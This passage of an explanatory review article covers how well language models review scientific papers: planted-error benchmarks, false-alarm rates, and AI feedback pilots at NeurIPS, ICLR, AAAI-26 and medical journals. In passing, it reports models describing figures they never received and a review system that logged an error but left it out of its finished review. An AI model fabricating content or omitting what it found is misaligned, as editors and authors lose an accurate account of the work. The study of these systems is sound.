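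Kim and colleagues defend the method by noting that AI judges agree with the scientists about as often as the scientists agree with each other. The highest agreement they report on correctness is 87.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7. But the scientists marked 88% of the comments in the first table as correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would agree with them about as often.

The same team used the benchmark to compare its own free tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, with two others that authors can use before submission:

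| Tool | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, up to 15 comments | GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 | 7.4 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, up to 5 comments | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 | 4.7 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | not disclosed | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7 | 11.1 |
| OpenAIReview | Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9 | 18.6 |

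The team highlights its tool's 95.5% precision, compared with less than 60% for the rivals. Much of this lead comes from the choice of model. When both tools use Claude Opus 4.7, the precision gap shrinks to 14 points and the F1 scores are close. The developers of one tool also designed the benchmark and ran the comparison, and the precision figures depend on a judge that scored GPT-5.2 far higher than the experts did. An independent test with human raters could easily change the ranking.

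Even if we accept the figures, the best tool depends on how many bad comments an author is willing to read to get more good ones. OpenAIReview made about 11 comments per paper that passed and 8 that didn't, while CMU Paper Reviewer made about 7 that passed and almost none that didn't.

When the team let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 comments instead of five, it made twice as many, and its precision didn't fall. This suggests that the five-comment limit didn't inflate the models' scores much, but the same lenient judge assessed these comments.

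### What models and humans emphasise at ICLR

Two other studies from 2026 used ICLR papers to compare the kinds of criticism that models and humans make, but did not check whether the criticisms were correct.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that language models and human reviewers shared several of the main themes in their criticisms, such as limits in the theory and small-scale experiments. The models put more emphasis on missing comparisons with other methods, and the humans on computing costs, but these were differences of degree. The study used 100 ICLR 2026 papers accepted as talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected, with the groups matched by topic. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each paper with the same prompt and no web access. Software grouped the weaknesses into 14 themes by similarity of wording.

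These differences may exist because the models and the human reviewers read different versions of the papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove the conference's decision from the PDFs, so the models probably read later versions. If authors had added a table of computing costs after a reviewer asked for one, the models would have had no missing table to point out.

All three models also rated the papers. They gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated the talks higher than the posters. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This comparison favours the humans, because the conference had used their ratings to make the decisions. Gemini gave much higher ratings than the other two models, and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper".

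Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, used a much larger sample, all 11,560 papers in their ICLR 2025 data, with 46,748 human reviews. Their AI reviewer was Gemma3-27B, a small open model, so the results say little about frontier models. Gemma also labelled each weakness and question by type:

| Measure | Human | Gemma | Gemma with expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses about ideas, contribution or limits, rather than facts and procedures | 45% | 38% | 41% |
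| How fully the reviewer argues for a weakness (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 44% | 37% | 31% |

Humans more often criticised the ideas behind a paper and asked questions that pointed to an improvement. Gemma gave more explicit reasons for its criticisms, and its questions more often asked authors to connect different parts of the study.

The last column comes from a test on 600 papers. With the expert prompt, Gemma had instructions to focus on the importance of the problem, the link between claims and evidence, and other things experienced reviewers care about. Its arguments became much more elaborate, but it criticised ideas only slightly more often, and fewer of its questions helped with revision. An editor could easily mistake the more elaborate reviews for more expert ones.

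Gemma's labels are only moderately reliable. When people checked 300 of them, Gemma agreed with the human checkers least on whether a criticism came with reasons (kappa 0.31), and the finding about fuller arguments depends on that label. Another open model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with people much better, and most of the main differences remained when Yang and colleagues used it to write or label the reviews. The finding about revision also fits the scientists' complaint that frontier models sometimes identify a problem without suggesting what to do about it.

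## Do models notice serious errors, and do they raise false alarms?

Scientists who rate the comments in a review find out which comments are right, but not which problems the review missed, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real paper. In a planted-error test, researchers add at least one known error to a paper and check whether the reviewer reports it. To measure false alarms as well, they need to check what the same reviewer says about sound papers or passages, which most of these tests don't do.

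### How to plant an error

Suppose the invented app trial had correctly analysed all 240 patients. A researcher could plant an error by rewriting the methods and Table 3 so that the main result covers only the 179 patients who finished. The paper would still read smoothly, but its conclusion would no longer follow. A review would count as finding the error if it included a question about the 61 missing patients, but not if it only included a request for "more detail on the methods".

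Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated this process, starting from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted the errors in four steps:

1. The model listed the paper's main claims and, for each one, edited the text to undermine it. It could change several passages so that the paper stayed consistent.
2. A fresh copy of the model discarded edits that gave themselves away or looked too easy to find.
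3. Another copy searched the altered paper for the error. If it succeeded, the team discarded that error too.
4. The team turned the surviving versions into PDFs and kept one error per paper from each model.

Only 5% of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 generated and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 were kept, which left 713 altered papers. Five models then searched the PDFs for errors. They returned up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first, rather than writing reviews. A passage counted as a hit if its wording was close enough to the altered text or if an AI judge matched the two. This scoring differed from two human annotators in only seven of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

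| Model | Error in first passage | Error in first three | Error in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Each planted error was supposed to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, yet GPT-5 ranked the error first in only 9% of papers. GPT-5's lead comes partly from its longer lists, which typically had nine passages, compared with four for Gemini.

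The detection rates are low partly because of step 3. GPT-5 had already missed all of its own errors in the test set, and it found 30.9% of them on a second attempt. The scoring was looser the second time, but some of the difference is probably due to chance, because a model can find an error in one run and miss it in the next.

### SPECS: finding errors while writing a review

Biswas and colleagues built a similar test, SPECS, to check the staged review system they had used at AAAI-26. GPT-5.4 made 783 altered versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, introducing the five kinds of flaw that give the test its name: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. An evaluation flaw might be a missing baseline or a misread result. Here the reviewer had to write an ordinary review, and an AI judge counted the flaw as found only if the review identified it explicitly.

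Two people also looked at 35 of the flaws and decided whether a reviewer should raise each one. The last column shows how often both said yes.

| Type of flaw | Altered papers | Single-prompt review | Staged system | Worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
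| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The staged system did better on every type of flaw. Its advantage was largest for story flaws, which require a reviewer to compare the paper's claims with evidence that may be many pages away.

The 63.9% is hard to interpret as a rate for serious errors, because both people thought 9 of the 35 sampled flaws were too minor to mention, so missing those would not be a failure. The staged system found 73% of the flaws in story, evaluations and correctness, where the two people accepted most of the sampled flaws, and 51% of those in presentation and significance. The human sample is small, but it suggests that the system finds serious flaws more often than the overall figure implies.

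Some of the flaws found were missing from the finished reviews. The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53.3% of them, but the finished reviews mentioned only 44.8%. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in another review system, which sometimes wrote an error in its working log and then left it out of the review. That system found 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one planted reasoning error each. It ran on a small model, but two rival systems running on a much larger one found only 21% and 15%.

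SPECS includes no reviews of the unaltered papers. A system could therefore raise its score by listing more possible faults, and the test wouldn't show how many were false alarms.

### Results in other fields

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. They tested the strongest models on 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, a free tool that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary.

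The tool helped most with errors that a reader can detect only by remembering other parts of the paper. Detection of flawed experiments rose from 67.0% to 85.2%, and of false claims from 67.0% to 83.3%. Detection of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign, rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. In SPECS, by contrast, correctness was the easiest category. One likely reason is that the AAAI-26 system used GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and could run Python, while Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without the reasoning mode.

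The prompt can matter as much as the tools. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. They tried both a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long prompt |
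|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini missed almost nine in ten errors. Two small open models trained on review data found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

In astrophysics, misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find. The team's own system, Skepthical, is required to open the cited papers. It found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Skepthical did not have this advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature in training.

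*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure. No system pointed out that these were missing, although without them readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the best one.

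Newer models still miss many known issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 92 papers, and no other model did so in more than 49. On average, models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the overstated claims in the prose.

These figures don't show whether a human reviewer would have done better. According to *Is AI review better than human review?*, a blog post by the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), Brian and colleagues tested whether AI or human reviewers could find more of the errors they had deliberately inserted into clinical trials. Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the exercise has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where a reviewer also has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether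 the experiment could answer it.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors can be too easy to find because the rest of the paper was written without them. If someone changes a number in the abstract, the correct number may still be in a table. An author who made the mistake at the start of the analysis would carry it through the whole paper, so the numbers would all agree. To find that error, a reviewer would have to recognize that the method was wrong or rerun the analysis.

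Language models also planted most of these errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model may plant the kinds of errors that other models easily notice, so the detection rates may overstate how well models catch the errors that experts care about. Xi and colleagues used two models to plant errors, but this only partly solves the problem, since both may tend to plant the same kinds.

But planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones, or not really be errors. FLAWS kept only errors that a model had failed to find. Models found nearly every error in the first version of Litvak's test, so he made the errors subtler and deleted information as well as changing it. Of 40 errors checked manually in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. A sensible reviewer might also leave out a planted typo to make room for a more important problem.

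Researchers therefore largely choose how difficult the test is, so it makes little sense to say that "AI finds 39% of errors" or "AI finds 72%". Comparisons within one test are more useful, such as the 21-point gain from the staged system in SPECS. To estimate how many real errors a model would find, researchers would also need to know which errors are common in real manuscripts. Litvak notes that nobody knows this even for psychology. If missing information is more common than wrong information, models would do worse on real papers than his results suggest.

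### Is a harsh review a false alarm?

Suppose a model reviews 100 articles from leading journals and asks for major revision or rejection of 70 of them. Some of those 70 verdicts may be correct rather than false alarms, because papers that pass peer review can still contain errors. If the app trial had appeared in a leading journal with its 61 dropouts missing from Table 3, a model would have been right to ask for major revision. The verdict also depends on the standard the model applies. Human reviewers often ask for major revisions to papers that the same journal later publishes, so a request for more work doesn't amount to a claim that the paper is unsound.

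A criticism can be called a false alarm only after someone has checked it and found that the problem doesn't exist. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them, even if all its comments are correct. A useful test would be to compare the model's verdicts on a paper and on a copy with a planted flaw. If both get "major revision", the verdicts don't show whether the model noticed the flaw.

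Models can also be too lenient. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. When the researchers supplied the figures, scores rose slightly and error detection fell.

An editor can learn somewhat more from the number of comments than from a uniformly harsh verdict. Nguyen and colleagues compared ICLR and NeurIPS papers that had done well on measures such as citations and review scores with papers that had done badly. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22.2 comments on the weaker papers and 15.8 on the stronger ones. Given one paper from each group, it made more comments on the weaker one 83% of the time, with ties counted as half. But since even the stronger papers received many comments, a long list of criticisms is normal and doesn't indicate a serious flaw.

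### How many of the flags are wrong?

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms directly by having each system review the 30 papers without planted errors. Another model picked out the clear claims of error, and AI judges and computer checks then classified each claim as true, false or ambiguous. Because the papers were real preprints, a system could get credit for finding an error that was already there.

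Most systems raised few false alarms. In astrophysics, every system except the two small open models had less than 9% of its flags judged false. In machine learning, six of nine systems had less than 10% judged false. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

These percentages are shares of flags, though, while a false-alarm rate is a share of sound papers or passages. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, and 12 (9%) were false, which is almost one false flag per paper. With the long prompt, it raised 69 flags, and 9 (13%) were false, so the percentage rose even though there were fewer false flags. Skepthical's low percentages correspond to about three false flags in astrophysics and four in machine learning, so up to a fifth or a quarter of the papers could have had one.

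Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. A weakness of this comparison is that Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical criticisms with Skepthical's own mathematics module. If that module makes mistakes, it would tend to accept Skepthical's criticisms and reject correct ones from other systems. The only human check covered error detection in a single paper and did not cover false alarms.

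Real users also complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6, and users voted against 283 of its comments. An AI judge attributed 109 of these votes to problems that didn't exist, 49 to trivial points, 43 to unreasonable requests for detail, and 63 to authors dismissing correct comments. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes show what users object to but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

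Using several models together catches more errors but also gives the author more false claims to deal with. In the same study, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. The study didn't count the false claims in the six reviews.

### What a flag is worth

An editor can't tell from the detection rate alone how likely a warning about a manuscript is to be right, because that also depends on the false-alarm rate and the share of manuscripts that are flawed.

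If 10 of 100 manuscripts have a serious flaw, a model that detects 60% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones would flag 6 flawed papers and 18 sound ones. Only 6 of its 24 flags, or a quarter, would be right. These three rates are made up for the example, and no study has measured all of them together.

In general, if $p$ is the share of papers that are flawed, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

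$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Papers flagged | Rightly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Detection rises from 60% to 90% | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| False alarms fall from 20% to 5% | 10.5 | 6 | 57% |
| 30 papers are flawed instead of 10 | 32 | 18 | 56% |

A much higher detection rate barely makes a flag more reliable, because most flags still come from the 90 sound papers. Reducing false alarms helps far more. But the tests described here mostly compare systems by detection rate, which a developer can raise by letting the system flag more.

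The model in the first example also leaves 76 papers unflagged, and 4 of them are flawed. An editor who assumed that every unflagged paper was sound would be wrong about one time in 19. A paper picked at random has a one in ten chance of being flawed, so the absence of a flag is some evidence that a paper is sound, but it can't replace a reviewer who checks the analysis.

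## What happened when conferences used it in real review?

Three large AI conferences have tried LLM feedback on papers still awaiting a decision, and the model's role grew each time. At NeurIPS 2024, it checked a form that authors fill in before they submit. At ICLR 2025, it advised reviewers on how to improve their reviews. At AAAI-26, it wrote a review of every paper.

### Checking authors' forms at NeurIPS 2024

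NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars and whether the abstract matches the results. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an optional assistant that sent GPT-4 the submission with one checklist answer at a time. GPT-4 marked each answer green (no significant concerns) or orange (needs improvement) and explained why. Only the authors received the results.

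Authors used the assistant on 234 submissions. Of the 63 people who answered a survey afterwards, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something because of it. When they signed up, the share who expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who later found it useful.

Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. GPT-4 treated a thought experiment as a real one, and its feedback included a request for details of the set-up. It also treated a paper as having human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability". The ratings were strict too, with every submission getting at least 8 orange marks out of 15 and more than half getting 12 or more. Authors could therefore tell little from the marks about what to fix first.

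Many of the planned changes were to the checklist rather than the research. Fourteen authors said they would expand the justifications for their answers, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. In 40 cases, authors ran the assistant twice on the same paper. More than half of the justifications they rewrote at least doubled in length, but longer justifications don't make a paper better. Goldberg and colleagues found that an author could get milder ratings by having an AI rewrite the justifications, even if the new text included invented claims.

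Tools for authors have since moved beyond checklists. Before ICML 2026, Jayaram and colleagues ran one that divides a paper into sections and comments on each.

### Advising reviewers at ICLR 2025

Human reviewers write vague comments too, and ICLR tried using a model to improve them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report the only large randomised trial of an LLM in live peer review so far. A journal version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The model didn't review papers itself. It looked for three kinds of problem in reviewers' comments:

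- vague or unjustified criticism, such as "not novel" with no mention of earlier work
- requests for something the paper already contains
- rude or personal remarks

The system used five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024. Two copies separately read the paper and the review and drafted advice. A third merged the two drafts. A fourth checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the paper and deleted advice that was wrong or nitpicking. The fifth put the result into a standard format, with each review comment followed by the advice on it.

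Four automatic tests then rejected advice that only praised the reviewer, addressed the authors by mistake, repeated what the reviewer had written or had formatting errors. If the advice failed any of them, the software started again from the beginning, and after a second failure it sent nothing. The tests didn't check whether the advice was right. Only the critic did, and it was the same model that had written the drafts.

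Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents. The advice appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only that reviewer and the program chairs could read it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

Two of the published examples show how differently reviewers used the advice. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that a table in the paper had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another had complained that a paper on image classification included little on other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The second comment became easier to act on, but the new part came from the model, and the authors would have read it as the reviewer's own.

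### What the randomisation establishes

Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, a random half, or all of the reviews were eligible for advice. This gave 22,467 reviews selected for advice and 22,364 in the control group. Apart from the advice, the two sets should be alike, with the same mix of careful and careless reviewers, so a difference too large to be chance is an effect of the advice.

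The system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its advice on another 829 failed the tests, so 15.7% of the selected reviews received no advice. (The preprint reports 7.9%, which is their share of all reviews at the conference.) The remaining 18,946 selected reviews received an average of 3.7 pieces of advice each.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Corrections of a few characters didn't count. The gap of 17 percentage points probably overstates the effect a little, because the control group still includes the kind of review that needed no advice. A stricter comparison counts every selected review. Even if none of the 3,521 reviews without advice changed, the update rate in the selected group was

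$$\frac{5{,}031}{22{,}467} \approx 22.4\%$$

The advice therefore raised the rate by at least 13 points, and more than doubled it.

The next table shows three other outcomes, in words. Only the first two columns of figures compare randomised groups.

| Average | Control group | Selected for advice | Received advice, did not update | Received advice, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7.0 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 80.3 |
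| Length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Length of the reviewer's replies | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

The abstract highlights the 80 extra words, but this figure covers only reviewers who chose to update, and they probably already differed from the others. For example, reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to update, and they may have been more organised or had more time. The randomised comparison supports an effect of 14 extra words per selected review. Thakkar and colleagues call this a 200% increase, which is true of the words added in revision (from 7 to 21), not of the length of the review.

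In the discussions that followed, selecting a review for advice made authors' rebuttals 6% longer and reviewers' replies 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. They may be right, since a clear request is easier to answer in detail, but a longer rebuttal is also more work for the author, and nobody judged whether the discussions were better.

The advice had little visible effect on the outcome for papers. Reviewers who received it were slightly more likely to change a score during the rebuttal period (31.7% compared with 30.6%), but the average change in scores was no different. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers in the two groups, the margin of error on that difference is nearly two points, so the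 result is consistent with both no effect and a rise of about three points in the acceptance rate.

### Did the reviews get better?

Two AI researchers compared 100 of the updated reviews with the original versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time.

*Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the ICLR blog by Zou and Thakkar, reports that LLM feedback improved review quality in 89% of cases. But the sample included only reviews whose reviewer had received three or four pieces of advice and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who received advice changed nothing. The comparison had no control group, and reviewers who revise without advice presumably improve their reviews too. Length may also have helped. Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly.

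Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of the 69,836 pieces of advice, or a little over one in six. The estimate comes from Claude, which compared the versions of each review and agreed with human labels on 92% of 222 test items. Almost half of the advice was to state a concern about the paper's methods more clearly. The system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood the paper, because it was instructed to do so only when certain and with an exact quotation.

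So the trial mostly tested whether advice from a model leads reviewers to make vague comments more specific, which it did for a minority of reviewers. It provides much less evidence about whether the revised comments were correct, because nobody checked them against the papers. A reviewer who called a paper "not novel" without a good reason may respond to the advice by adding a bad reason.

Reviewers were lukewarm about the tool. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of them and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the average rating was 4.51 for relevance, 4.22 for actionability and 3.88 for being constructive. Some who hadn't revised their reviews said the advice was redundant or only about wording, and one gave "laziness" as the reason. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.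 They could have been set in their ways, or their reviews could have needed less improvement, and we can't tell which from the survey.

In the survey, 56.9% of respondents said they had revised their review after receiving the advice, but the trial's records put the figure for all recipients at 26.6%. Some respondents may have counted tiny edits, but people who volunteer to answer questions about a tool also seem much more likely to have used it. This is a reason for caution about AAAI-26, where most of the evidence comes from a survey.

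### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. Biswas and colleagues added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track. The AI review included no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human review.

GPT-5 wrote the reviews with the five-stage system that beat a single prompt in the SPECS test. Each stage also received the findings from earlier stages. When GPT-5 searched the web for related work, its instructions were to use only work published at relevant venues and to disregard preprints. This rule protects authors from unfavourable comparisons with unreviewed work, but in a field where many results first appear as preprints, it could also cause the review to miss a closely competing paper.

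The whole job took less than a day and cost under one dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing credits to cover it. OpenAI's servers kept no record of the papers or reviews. The team first ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output before processing the rest. It has not published the exact prompts, so that authors can't write papers to suit them or hide instructions aimed at them. This also means outside researchers can't reproduce the system exactly.

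A second model, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, flagged reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing parts and revealed author names. People then checked the flagged reviews, mainly for problems other than scientific mistakes. Because o4-mini didn't have the papers, it couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. Apart from the early inspection of a sample, GPT-5 was responsible for checking that in its own draft.

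The team did test for invented references, a common fault of earlier models. It checked the 1,356 references in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one error, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

### Who read the AI review, and when

The AI review had more opportunity to influence the senior committee than to influence the ordinary reviewers. According to AAAI's instructions for reviewers, two people reviewed each paper in the first of two phases without access to the AI review. Senior committee members could read the AI review as soon as it was ready, and they used all three reviews to decide which papers should go on to Phase 2. The reviewers saw it only when a paper was rejected or when its authors were about to respond.

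In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI told authors that they could rebut the AI review as they would a human one, but only if their paper reached Phase 2. If a false criticism contributed to a paper's rejection in Phase 1, the authors learned of it along with the rejection. The same is true of a false criticism by a human reviewer, but every paper received an AI review, so a mistake that GPT-5 tended to make could have affected many papers.

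### What authors and reviewers thought

Biswas and colleagues attached an optional questionnaire to each review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

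| Criterion | AI reviews better (+) or worse (−) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors in the paper | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Making technical errors in the review | −0.22 |
| Wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

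The AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain them. A long review that checks every equation has more chances both to find errors and to make them. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues described AI reviewers in other fields similarly.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

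Only 13.8% of committee respondents said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviews had little to offer, because most reviewers read the AI review after writing their own, and for papers rejected in Phase 1 they read it after the decision. Those who did change their minds may not have done so for good reasons, and someone would have had to check the criticisms that persuaded them to find out.

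The 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes, help explain the scores. Respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticism into concrete revisions, and most often complained that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Many also complained about nitpicking and length. One otherwise enthusiastic author wrote that the review leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". Others worried that authors would start writing for the AI, or that people would gradually lose the skill of reviewing.

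### How far the survey can be trusted

Few eligible people answered the survey. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of the 22,977 AI reviews. Participation was unpaid and anonymous, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), so the respondents were probably people with strong opinions or an interest in the experiment. The survey still drew enough responses that the differences in the table are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect who chose to answer.

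Respondents also knew which review came from the AI. Some may have judged it by a lower standard, since 55.6% said it exceeded what they expected from AI. Others objected to AI reviewing on principle and may have rated it lower for that reason. It's hard to say which bias was stronger.

Authors probably viewed the AI reviews more favorably partly because those reviews gave no score. A human reviewer who gave a paper a 3 was arguing for rejection, while the AI review made no recommendation, so authors whose papers were rejected had more reason to resent the human reviews. This can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

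A less obvious problem is that different groups rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied only 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. The overall averages pool everyone, so they can differ even if nobody prefers either kind. Suppose that authors give every review 0.2 for thoroughness and committee members give every review 0.8. The averages would then be

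$$\text{AI: } 0.29 \times 0.2 + 0.71 \times 0.8 \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{human: } 0.65 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.8 \approx 0.41$$

The AI reviews would appear to lead by 0.22 even if each group rated both kinds equally. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members, so the mix of authors and committee members doesn't fully explain the real lead. But the figures in the table reflect both real preferences and the make-up of the two samples, so small differences such as the 0.11 for unhelpful suggestions mean very little.

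AAAI's pilot had no control group. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so we can't tell whether the AI reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted or improved its decisions. ICLR could estimate the effect of its much more modest tool because it didn't use the tool on half the reviews. If AAAI had given AI reviews to a random half of its papers, it could have compared acceptance rates, discussion length and the number of serious errors reviewers found.

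AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, with a system revised based on the first round. According to its call for papers, reviewers will again see the AI review only after submitting their own, and the AI review will have no formal role in decisions. Every main-track paper is again due to receive an AI review, so there will be no group without one for comparison.

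## What have medical journals found?

Medical journals have been more cautious than the AI conferences. In their studies, models review manuscripts alongside human referees or after them, and editors make their decisions without the models' comments. The early tests were very small. In 2023, Biswas, Dobaria and Cohen praised ChatGPT's critical analysis after trying it on one manuscript, and in 2025, Marrella and colleagues compared reviews of 11 hand surgery articles.

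Two larger studies, published within two months of each other in 2026, came to nearly opposite conclusions. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues tested two models on ophthalmology manuscripts and advised against using current AI in the review process (*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, 2026). Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues found that AI reviews of cardiology manuscripts matched the editors' decisions about as often as human reviews did, and scored higher for quality (*AI as a peer reviewer*, 2026).

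### Ophthalmology: 300 manuscripts and one short prompt

Moshirfar and colleagues randomly sampled 300 manuscripts submitted to three ophthalmology journals between June 2023 and July 2024. Moshirfar had handled all of them as editor, and 324 ophthalmologists had written 705 reviews of them.

The team gave each PDF to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a two-sentence prompt. The prompt described the model as an invited journal reviewer and requested "major positive or negative comments" and one of four verdicts, from acceptance to rejection. It didn't name the journal or ask where in the manuscript each problem was.

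Two members of the team then scored the reviews of 200 manuscripts on four scales from 0 to 3:

| Scale | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 2.94 | 2.40 | 2.58 |
| Detail and specificity | 2.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Critical analysis of the results | 2.81 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Support from the literature | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

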